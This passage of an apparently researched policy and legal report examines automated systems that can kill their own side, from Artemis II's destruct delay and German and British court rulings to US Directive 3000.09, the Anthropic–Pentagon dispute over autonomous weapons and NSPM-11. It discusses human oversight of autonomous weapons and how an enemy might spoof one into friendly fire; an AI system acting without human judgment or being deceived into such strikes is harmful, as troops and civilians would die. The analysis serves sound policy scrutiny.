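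For Artemis II, NASA added a delay to the rocket's destruct system so that the escape system could pull the crew's capsule clear. In NASA's countdown schedule (2026), the escape system becomes available 5 minutes 20 seconds before launch and the destruct system is armed 50 seconds later, so the crew have a means of escape by the time the rocket can be destroyed. According to NASA's *Resilience Launch Escape System Armed* (2020), the Dragon capsule's escape system can carry its crew away at any point from liftoff to orbit, which takes about 12 minutes.

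Crew escape systems have an encouraging but short record. NASA's standard lists three crewed rockets that failed catastrophically on the launch pad or during the climb. Both Soyuz crews had an escape system and survived, while the *Challenger* crew had none and died. These emergencies came from rocket failures rather than destruct commands, but a crew has to get clear of an explosion in either case.

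The delay also puts people on the ground at more risk. The Artemis rocket's two solid-fuel boosters cannot be shut down once lit. In the earlier example, the landing point would move another 6 km during a three-second delay with the engines still burning. Range staff can allow for this by drawing the limit line 6 km further from the town, but the computer or the officer would then have to end some flights that might have recovered. Moving the line would make the crew more likely to have to abandon the rocket, though the delay would improve their chances of surviving when they did.

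An unplanned delay would have no such allowance. On the first full Starship test flight, launched in April 2023 with nobody aboard, the autonomous system issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired, but there was an "unexpected delay" before the rocket broke up, according to Aerospace America. If the rocket had been heading for a town, the delay might have killed people on the ground even though the computer had made the right decision.

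On the day of the Artemis II launch, engineers found a fault that would have kept anyone on the ground from sending the destruct signal. They fixed and tested the equipment before launch, as FOX 4's *Artemis II* reports. The repair protected the public. The fault posed no direct danger to the astronauts, who would arguably have been safer without a working destruct system.

### What a machine has to know, and who gets out

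The rocket rule is much easier to automate than the decision to seal a compartment. It needs only the rocket's position and speed and a set of stored lines, much as a naval gun's firing cut-out needs only the direction of the barrel. A machine that sealed or gassed a compartment would need information on whether the fire was real, who was inside and how soon they could leave. On *Nerpa*, the only indication of a fire may have been a temperature reading.

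The engineers who write the rule for destroying a rocket also have more time than an officer at a hatch, who may have less than a minute. They can draw the lines and test the software before launch, when no one is in danger and others can challenge their choices. The designers of *Nerpa*'s gas system had years, but according to RusNavy they did not use the time to make sure people could survive a release.

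Even the crewed version of the rocket rule does not guarantee that the astronauts escape. NASA's standard requires a delay before destruction to give them time to get away, but it does not require the system to confirm that the capsule has gone. If the escape motor fails, the charges could still fire when the delay ends, because the public's safety then takes priority over the crew's. The standard lets the crew override an automatic escape only when this would not cause a catastrophe, which seems to rule out cancelling an escape that a destruct command has started.

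This order of priority is easier to defend because the astronauts chose to fly on a rocket they knew carried destruct charges, while the people on the ground did not choose to live under its path. For commercial flights, the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* requires informed consent from crew and passengers. Sailors learn in training that a hatch may be closed with them still inside, though many are under orders to be aboard. The shipyard workers on *Nerpa* presumably knew about its gas system, but they could not have agreed to breathe the wrong gas. Passengers on a hijacked airliner have not agreed to any such risk, and courts have had to consider this problem.

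A ship's gas system could copy part of the rocket design by sounding an alarm and then waiting before releasing the gas. But astronauts are already strapped into the vehicle that will carry them away, while sailors have to find a ladder, perhaps in smoke, and climb it one at a time. A delay long enough for *Nerpa*'s normal crew might have been far too short when the submarine carried nearly three times as many people.

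## Court rulings on how far a state may endanger its own soldiers and citizens

The law of war has detailed rules on killing, but few of them cover a force that kills its own people. Most limits on this come from constitutions, human rights law and the law of negligence, and courts have had few chances to define them.

### Why the law of war mostly does not apply

The rules on fighting mostly govern attacks, which Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". When barrier troops shoot at their own retreating infantry, they are not attacking in this sense. The rule of proportionality does not protect the infantry either. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Harm to soldiers on either side does not count, so a general could accept 500 deaths in his own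 ranks to take a worthless hill without breaking the rule. The rule does cover harm to civilians who are the attacker's fellow citizens, so the UN Commission of Inquiry could apply it to Israeli tank fire at Be'eri.

The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* argues against relying only on the treaty's definition of "attack", because the word is also used in Geneva law, the branch that protects particular people and objects. But Geneva law gives a force's own members only a little more protection. Of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the first two protect the wounded, sick and shipwrecked of every side. The third protects prisoners in enemy hands, and the fourth mainly protects civilians under the control of a state that is not their own. The Opinio Juris blog post *ICC Appeals Chamber Says A War Crime Does Not Have to Violate IHL* (2017) concludes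 that under the first two conventions, violence between members of one force breaks the law of war only if the victim is wounded, sick or shipwrecked.

On this view, an officer who kills a wounded comrade to prevent his capture breaks the First Geneva Convention. If the comrade is unhurt, the officer may be guilty of murder under his own country's law but not of a war crime. For a long time hardly anyone questioned this. Kenny and McDermott (2019, *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*) searched the leading textbooks and journals and found only two works on the subject from before 2017.

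### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre. About half an hour after the hijacking began, it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed and did not resist arrest.

This scare and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass its Aviation Security Act of 2005. The act allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Pilots first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and divert it. They could also fire warning shots or try to force it to land. Only the defence minister or a deputy could order them to shoot it down.

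Six people who often flew challenged the law, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was the division of powers. The constitution let the armed forces help in a disaster, but the court held that they could not use military weapons to do so. If a disaster affected more than one German state, the decision to deploy them also belonged to the whole cabinet, even when time was short.

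The court softened the first of these points in 2012, when its two senates jointly decided that the armed forces could use military weapons at home in an exceptional emergency of catastrophic proportions. They kept the requirement for a cabinet decision, which would be hard to meet while an airliner was approaching a city. They did not change the other ground for the 2006 ruling, the passengers' right to life and human dignity.

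Under the German constitution, the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane can neither escape the hijackers nor do anything about an order to shoot it down. The state would be killing them "as a means to save others".

It is doubtful that the passengers are used as a "means". The test applied earlier to the Hannibal Directive was whether the plan fails if the victim lives. Here the plan does not depend on the passengers' deaths, since shooting down the aircraft would work just as well if it were empty. The court's argument about what the state owes the passengers is more convincing. They are victims of a crime and have the same claim to protection as anyone on the ground, but the state would kill them instead of protecting them.

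The court then dealt with several arguments for allowing the shot:

- Passengers who board an aircraft know the risk and so consent to it. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers will die anyway. The court answered that a person's right to life does not shrink with the time they have left, and that nobody on the ground could be sure they were doomed.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. To the court, this denied that they were human beings.
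- Citizens owe their lives to the community if it cannot otherwise survive. The court left open whether such a duty could ever exist, since a hijacker who wants to kill people on the ground does not threaten the existence of the state.
- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means the constitution allows.

The evidence on the second argument came from groups representing pilots and cabin crew. A pilots' association told the court that an interceptor can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew union said that messages pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board could change within seconds. On 11 September, the passengers of the fourth aircraft may have forced it off course.

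This uncertainty matters a great deal if a minister only counts lives. Suppose an aircraft carries 100 people and would kill 1,000 more if it hit its target. Shooting it down would kill 100 people, while the expected number of deaths from holding fire is 1,100 multiplied by the probability that the hijacker means to crash. The minister should then shoot whenever that probability is above about 9 per cent. If it were just above 9 per cent each time, roughly ten of every eleven aircraft he destroyed would otherwise have landed safely. But while he waits for better evidence, the aircraft gets closer to the city, where the wreckage will fall on people. Witnesses told the court that nobody should shoot if falling debris was certain to harm people in a densely populated area.

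The dignity argument does not depend on these doubts. Even if the minister knew that the aircraft would hit a full stadium, a law allowing him to kill the passengers would still be void. This is the hardest part of the ruling to accept, because the spectators are innocent too and, as the court observed of people in a target area, usually cannot get out of the way. The court's answer relies on a distinction between killing people and failing to save them. Anyone who rejects that distinction will think the court was wrong about the stadium, though perhaps right about most cases a minister would actually face, in which the facts are unclear.

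The court found that shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers aboard, would not violate human dignity. Attackers can turn away or land at any time, so the court held them responsible for any remaining doubt about their intentions.

The court also left it to the criminal courts to decide what should happen to a minister who gave the order anyway. A judge might convict him, or might excuse him because of the terrible position he was in. That possibility would not help with a machine, because somebody would have to approve its rule in advance, while no aircraft was in danger. That is close to what the court forbade parliament to do. No court has ruled on such a machine, but it seems to follow that Germany could not lawfully set an air defence system to destroy hijacked airliners, however accurate the system became. A system that destroyed only drones would avoid the problem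 if it could reliably confirm that nobody was aboard.

The ruling's implications for soldiers are less certain. The court was considering deployments outside a state of war, and passengers with no military duties. A German warship that automatically sealed a burning compartment would also sacrifice people who could do nothing about it. But the crew have trained for this, the same rule protects each of them when the fire is in another compartment, and sealing a hatch is different from firing a weapon at them. A court could distinguish the two cases on any of these grounds.

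### British soldiers and the duty of care

On the fourth day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Challenger II tank fired on another near Basra, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injuring Lance Corporal Daniel Twiddy and Trooper Andrew Julien. The two survivors and Allbutt's widow sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence. According to the Court of Appeal's *Allbutt, Ellis, Smith v MOD*, they alleged that the ministry had failed to provide available technology against friendly fire and had not trained crews well enough to recognise vehicles.

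The highest court heard the case together with claims over two soldiers killed in Snatch Land Rovers by roadside bombs. Their families relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The ministry asked the judges to dismiss all the claims without a trial.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), all seven judges agreed that British soldiers in Iraq remained within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights. Three years earlier, the court had held that soldiers lost this protection when they left their base. The judges split four to three on the remaining issues, according to Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules*, and the majority let the claims go to trial.

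The ministry's main defence to the tank claims was combat immunity, a doctrine that excludes liability for negligence in combat. According to New Law Journal's *Armed forces* (2013), it covers active operations even when no enemy is present, as well as planning and preparation for operations in which troops may come under attack. Unlike a factory owner, the ministry has no duty to maintain a safe system of work in battle.

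The majority refused to extend the immunity any further. Lord Hope said that the tank claims were about training and "the provision of technology and equipment", as quoted in *MoD told by Supreme Court it does have a 'duty of care'* by Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors. People usually make decisions about training and equipment when they have time to think and are not under fire. The gunner who fired at Allbutt's tank had to decide in battle, but the claimants did not base their case on his decision.

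Lord Hope was also cautious about the right to life. He said courts should not place an "impossible" or "disproportionate" burden on the authorities, New Law Journal reports. The judges allowed the claimants to try to prove that the ministry had been negligent or had breached someone's right to life, but did not find that it had done either.

The line between preparation and battle is hard to draw. If a ministry has identification equipment for only half its tanks a week before an invasion, sending the other half without it is both a decision about equipment and part of planning an operation. The majority left such questions to a trial judge who would know the facts. The disadvantage is that the ministry cannot be sure beforehand which of its decisions a court will examine.

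The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 has since prevented courts from allowing most claims for injury or death on operations abroad after six years. The period can start later if the claimant did not know the relevant facts. Courts could previously admit late claims without any fixed cut-off.

The bill's supporters presented it chiefly as protection for veterans against repeated investigation. Mallory (2020), in *Folk Heroes, Villains and the Overseas Operations Bill*, describes a House of Commons debate attended by many former soldiers, one of whom wanted to educate the House "from our perspective". But the six-year time limit also applies to soldiers who sue the ministry. This could matter in cases involving complicated weapons, because technical causes can take years to emerge. Hawley's account of a false missile track in the death of the American pilot Nathan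 White appeared 14 years after he was shot down. A British family in that position would have to persuade a court that the six years had started later than the death.

The 2021 Act did not abolish the distinction between battlefield decisions and earlier ones, so automating a decision could expose the ministry to more scrutiny in court. If a commander under missile attack decides to accept a greater risk to friendly aircraft, combat immunity will probably protect the ministry from a claim. If engineers build the same choice into the software years earlier, it looks more like a decision about equipment, which a court may examine even though the machine acts in the middle of a battle. This is an inference from *Smith*, which was not about automatic weapons. The ministry would have a better defence if an officer had chosen the setting the night before an attack, since immunity extends to such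 preparations.

Claimants might also find an automated rule easier to challenge than a gunner's decision, because the criteria would be in writing and experts could test whether better ones were available when the ministry bought the system. The Tornado's loss shows what such a claim could look like, since the RAF's board thought Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. But Patriot was an American system under American control, and a British court would have had much less scope to judge its design than to judge the Tornado's IFF.

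### Crimes within an armed group

*Smith* was about carelessness. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes, has considered whether a fighter can commit a war crime against a member of his own force.

Bosco Ntaganda was deputy chief of staff of an armed group that fought in Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2002 and 2003. Prosecutors charged him with many crimes against outsiders and with the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in his own group. His lawyers argued that the law of war did not cover crimes between members of the same force.

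The appeal judges unanimously disagreed in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Ntaganda* (2017). They started with the court's founding treaty, which limits some war crimes to victims with a protected status, such as prisoners of war or people taking no active part in the fighting. Its provisions on rape and sexual slavery contain no such limit.

The treaty also requires judges to read these provisions within "the established framework of international law", so a general rule excluding a force's own members from protection could still have helped Ntaganda. The judges found no such rule. The law has protected a force's own wounded since 1864. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and governs civil wars, protects people taking no active part in the fighting, whichever side they belong to.

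Several earlier decisions supported the opposite view, and two of them concerned killings. In 1948 a Dutch court-martial held that a member of Japan's intelligence service had not committed a war crime by ordering the execution of a member of the Japanese army. In 1950 a Dutch court reached the same conclusion about German occupation troops who had killed a Dutchman serving with them. The International Criminal Court attributed the first decision to the Allies' aim of punishing crimes against their own nationals, and thought the second was wrong because it overlooked the protection of the wounded.

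In 2009, the Special Court for Sierra Leone said the law of armed conflict was never meant to criminalise violence between members of the same armed group. It based this on the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, since a group cannot take its own members prisoner. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) later accepted that reasoning for prisoners of war but saw no reason to extend it to the other Geneva Conventions.

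The International Criminal Court (ICC) judges in the Ntaganda case admitted the "seemingly unprecedented nature" of their conclusion. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose commentaries on the Geneva Conventions carry great weight with lawyers, had already said that Common Article 3 protects soldiers from their own side. Newton (2017) objected in *Contorting Common Article 3* that this view rested on the charges in the Ntaganda case itself, and that the prosecutor had proudly called her theory "an innovation". The ICC then cited the commentary in support of its ruling. The judges replied that having few sources did not make the commentary wrong. That is true, but a commentary based on the charges in a case is not independent evidence for a ruling in that case.

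The ruling is still persuasive on the crimes it dealt with. No military purpose can justify rape, whoever the victim is, and the judges observed that this holds even for a person whom an enemy could lawfully kill. The ruling cannot simply be extended to killing, because the law of war often permits killing. It establishes that membership of the same force does not automatically exclude a victim, but leaves open when killing a comrade is a war crime.

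The judges required a link to the armed conflict to keep ordinary crimes out of their court. Evidence of a link can include whether the act served the aims of a military campaign or was part of the offender's official duties. A soldier's murder of a roommate over money would not meet this requirement, but shooting deserters under orders probably would. In 2019 the trial judges found Ntaganda guilty on 18 counts, including rape and sexual slavery, and the International Criminal Court's *Ntaganda case* records that the appeal judges confirmed the conviction.

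A tribunal in Cambodia considered whether a regime's attack on its own soldiers could be a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled the country from 1975 to 1979, had purged whole units of their own army. In February 2017 one of the tribunal's investigating judges concluded that such an attack could qualify, provided that the soldiers were not helping an enemy. The cases in which he gave this opinion never came to trial. His opinion was far from settled law, because the tribunal's appeal judges had recently cited an older ruling from the Yugoslavia tribunal that soldiers do not have civilian status.

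Kenny and McDermott compare the two courts and find gaps in the reasoning of both, but also a shared approach that starts from the victim's situation. They ask whether the victim was out of the fight and where his allegiance lay for war crimes, and whether he was a lawful target for crimes against humanity. They also suggest that a soldier may count as out of the fight while his own side is committing a crime against him, because he cannot be fighting at that moment. This is convincing for a soldier whose comrades have disarmed him and locked him up, but less so for one whose officer shoots him in the back as he fires at the enemy, since he was taking an active part in the fighting until he was shot.

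### Standing orders to kill one's own side

No international court has decided whether people commit a crime by giving a machine a rule to kill members of its own force. At the International Criminal Court, the defendants would be the people who wrote, approved or switched on the rule, since the court tries only human beings. A friendly-fire accident would not be enough for a conviction, because war crimes generally require intent, or at least knowledge of what will happen.

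The clearest case would be a rule to kill wounded soldiers before the enemy could reach them. Such a rule would violate the protection that the wounded have had since 1864, and the victims' being on the same side would be no defence.

A rule like the Hannibal Directive is harder to classify. An unhurt captive is out of the fight but in the enemy's hands, and lawyers usually understand Common Article 3 as protecting people in a force's own power. Moreover, the force's intended targets are his captors. *Ntaganda* therefore gives only limited support to the view that the Israeli order was flagrantly illegal. That view probably has to rest on national law or the right to life. Under *Smith*, a British soldier captured abroad would keep his right to life if he remained within British jurisdiction, though a court would allow wide discretion over decisions made during the pursuit.

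The makers of a machine that shot every soldier who retreated past a line would be in more danger of prosecution than an officer who shot one man in a panic. The link to the conflict would be obvious, and a written rule would show that the killings were intended. If the machine operated along a whole front, prosecutors could also argue that the killings were systematic, as crimes against humanity require. They would still have to persuade the judges to follow the Cambodian investigating judge and treat the retreating soldiers as civilians.

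## US policy on autonomous weapons and the international talks of 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applies when officials decide whether to build a weapon and issue it to troops, whereas courts judge a killing after it has happened. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, and a senator warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire against American troops. The Pentagon had already clashed with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. In November, governments meeting in Geneva could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on such weapons.

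### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by whether the system or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is autonomous in automatic mode, even though an operator can stop it, and semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode.

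The best-known rule requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

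The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not ban any autonomous weapons. In an article for War on the Rocks, a participant in the 2023 update described the opposite beliefs as myths. The text supports this, since it explains how officials can approve a weapon that will select its own targets. A commander might exercise the required judgment hours beforehand, by deciding where to switch the weapon on and for how long.

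Several other clauses could protect friendly troops, and each bears on an accident described earlier:

- A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. A gun that followed a falling drone down towards another ship, as *El Paso*'s Phalanx may have done in 1989, would probably break this rule.
- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. In 2003 a Patriot director did not realise that his order to ready the launchers would let the system fire.
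- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and look for behaviour that nobody expected. Officials must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. Moving a battery from airspace full of enemy missiles to airspace full of friendly aircraft would be such a change.
- The armed services must certify that operators have learned what the system can do, and must teach them its limits. Patriot crews in 2003 had not learned how often its labels were wrong.

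The rules for semi-autonomous weapons allow more automation than they appear to. The computer may find, track, identify and rank targets, provided that the operator decides which to select. An operator who approves a shot based on a mistaken label, as the crew that destroyed the Tornado did, has still made that decision. Missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the user's procedures "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. According to Hawley's account of Nathan White's death, an interceptor launched at a false track switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft.

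### Which deaths count as unintended

One stated purpose of the directive is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

This definition covers ordinary fratricide, such as the Tornado's loss, but excludes most accepted harm. Suppose an army programmed a drone to fire at any vehicle carrying off a captured soldier. The captors would be the intended targets, and the captive's death would be collateral damage, which would count as unintended only if it exceeded what the law, the rules and the commander allowed. The law's rule of proportionality does not count harm to soldiers, and the commander would have approved the program knowing that the captive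 might die. The definition also excludes deliberate force, because if commanders order a machine to shoot a mutineer, the mutineer is the intended target.

Such a weapon would still need a legal review, and officials could reject the weapon. But most of the directive's safeguards are meant to make a machine do what its commanders want, so they offer little protection to someone whose death the commanders have ordered or accepted.

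Even for fratricide, the directive's aim is limited. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That is sensible, because a weapon must be able to fire to defend against missiles. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although its rate of about one wrong shot in 20,000 friendly flights may sound acceptable. An official who approved that rate would be accepting such losses in advance, even though each one would still count as unintended.

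### Weapons exempt from senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. At the first review, the officials verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which include friendly troops. The directive never mentions friendly forces by name, so this clause is their most direct protection.

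Air defence weapons are usually exempt from this review. The directive's exemption applies to autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all be used in this way. The exemption therefore covers the kinds of US weapon most often involved in the friendly-fire accidents described earlier.

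Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review. Treating them differently makes sense because the people they defend may die if they fire too late. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is defending, not on who else is nearby. A battery qualifies however many friendly aircraft are in its airspace. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment does not protect friendly aircrews either, because a crewed fighter counts as equipment.

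Requiring an operator to supervise the weapon can also achieve little in practice. By definition, a supervising operator can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a sailor watching a Phalanx that fires two seconds after detecting a target could hardly do that.

Some uses fall near the edge of the exemption. The Patriots near Karbala in 2003 were protecting an army division in the field, which is neither a base nor a vehicle. Under the 2023 text, commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon in automatic mode outside the exempt categories. Had this rule applied in 2003, someone might at least have had to consider whether automatic mode suited that mission.

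Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a measure requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress's defence committees within 30 days, including the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

The directive does not cover mines or autonomous systems that are not weapons, such as a submarine's gas release or a rocket's destruct unit. It also lacks clear rules for software that recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Treating it as one would close a gap, because a wrong recommendation can kill friendly troops whichever weapon is used.

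### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. The new policy required companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to let it deploy them for "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the company rejected changes that would have removed these safeguards, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

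Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to weapons that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. This category is narrower than the directive's, which includes Patriot in automatic mode even though a crew switches it on and can halt it. Anthropic did not refuse all military work. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, its model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

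The directive that requires appropriate levels of human judgment stayed in force after the January memo, and a Pentagon official cited it as current policy in June. Human Rights Watch also wrote that the memo had "apparently" removed this requirement, but that seems too strong.

Allowing only lawful uses does little to protect friendly troops, because the law of war has few rules on harm to a force's own side. A weapon could be lawful to use and still mistake friendly aircraft for missiles far too often. Testing and Pentagon policy have to address that problem. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. A refusal can still cause a delay if the competitor's models are worse or if the dispute leads officials to reconsider the risk.

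### The order to revise the directive

The President's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires annual reviews after that, whereas Pentagon directives normally need one only every ten years. The update has to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable.

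The memorandum does not instruct Hegseth to weaken the directive. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition even if nobody approved its shots. Correction might come in time if the danger develops slowly, but if a gun or missile strikes within seconds, correction may protect only the next aircraft.

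Another clause seems to respond to the dispute with Anthropic, though it names no company. "To protect American warfighters", agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

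Troops would be in danger if a supplier could switch off their air defences during an attack, but Anthropic's refusal to allow a use from the start is different from turning off a system that troops already rely on. The clause could also lead to deaths in some cases. A company that discovered its model was mistaking friendly jets for missiles could warn the Pentagon, but it could not shut the model down or install a major correction until officials agreed. Requiring their agreement is probably still better in a war, because a supplier cannot see what else is attacking the unit, but it means somebody in the Pentagon has to be ready to act on such a warning within minutes.

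### Whether a new directive exists

The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September, nearly three weeks after the deadline, and mentioned revising it only as a proposal. Tech Jacks Solutions told defence contractors to confirm for themselves whether the Pentagon had issued the update and whether it changed the level of human control their systems needed.

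A missed deadline is more likely than a secret revision, since the Pentagon cleared the 2023 text for public release. But the President's memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so there may be new rules on military AI that the public cannot see.

The Pentagon meanwhile kept expanding its use of these weapons. A November memo was intended to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons could qualify for the supervised-defence exemption, and they will often operate where friendly drones and aircraft are also flying. Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

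### Senator Gallego's letter

On 12 June Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards risked friendly fire against US and allied troops as well as harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire resulting from an AI system's recommendation to a person.

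Gallego also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick an autonomous weapon into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. The earlier accidents did not clearly involve such deception. Gallego offered no example and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk. The idea is plausible, because an enemy could imitate the speed and course by which a system recognises missiles, for instance by sending a drone in behind returning aircraft. The 2023 directive already lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and requires tests against enemies who adapt. Gallego was concerned that a revision in 90 days might cut those tests short.

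About a week later he told NOTUS that he had received no reply. A Pentagon official gave NOTUS a general assurance that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This appears to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon and remains responsible for it, but troops flying past an automatic battery might reasonably take the statement as a promise that someone will check before it fires.

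Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons. Armed forces have a strong interest in not shooting down their own aircraft, but the US Army did not fix Patriot's friendly-fire problem before the 2003 war, even though tests had repeatedly shown it throughout the 1990s.

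Recent evidence on how carefully the Pentagon handles AI is mixed. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines. But three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, and monitoring is how the military would find out that a system had begun to misidentify friendly forces. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

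In a speech in January, Hegseth argued that the dangers of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

Wood and Hamilton explain why testing is likely to come under pressure even without a new directive. Armies want to retrain AI models on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

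The arithmetic is discouraging for rare errors. Suppose a system wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in 20,000. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake is

(1 − 1/20,000)^*n*

which falls to 5 per cent at about 60,000 trials. Testers who want to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is lower than this therefore need some 60,000 trials in a row without a wrong shot. If the supplier retrains the model the following month, the result no longer strictly applies.

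Flying 60,000 real aircraft past a battery to test each version is impractical. Simulations can provide that many test cases, and the directive encourages automated testing, but a simulation helps only if its friendly aircraft fail in the ways real ones do. A simulation in which every transponder worked would have missed the fault that led to the Tornado's loss.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of starting at the end. This should catch some bad assumptions early. It would not reduce the number of trials needed, and advisers who work with the engineers every day may find it harder to tell them to stop.

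### The Senate committee's bill

Congress could put some of the directive's safeguards into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from revising them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require appropriate levels of human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also write the existing review process into law and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

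NOTUS criticises the bill for not describing what human judgment would look like. According to the Arms Control Association's longer list of the bill's requirements, people must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These provisions describe the equipment an operator must have, but not how much time or information the operator needs to make a judgment. *Gettysburg*'s captain could have stopped either launch in 2024 but did not, because he believed the targets were missiles.

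In White's case, a full record of the system's reasoning might have settled whether the Patriot radars were tracking a real aircraft, at least for people allowed to see the record.

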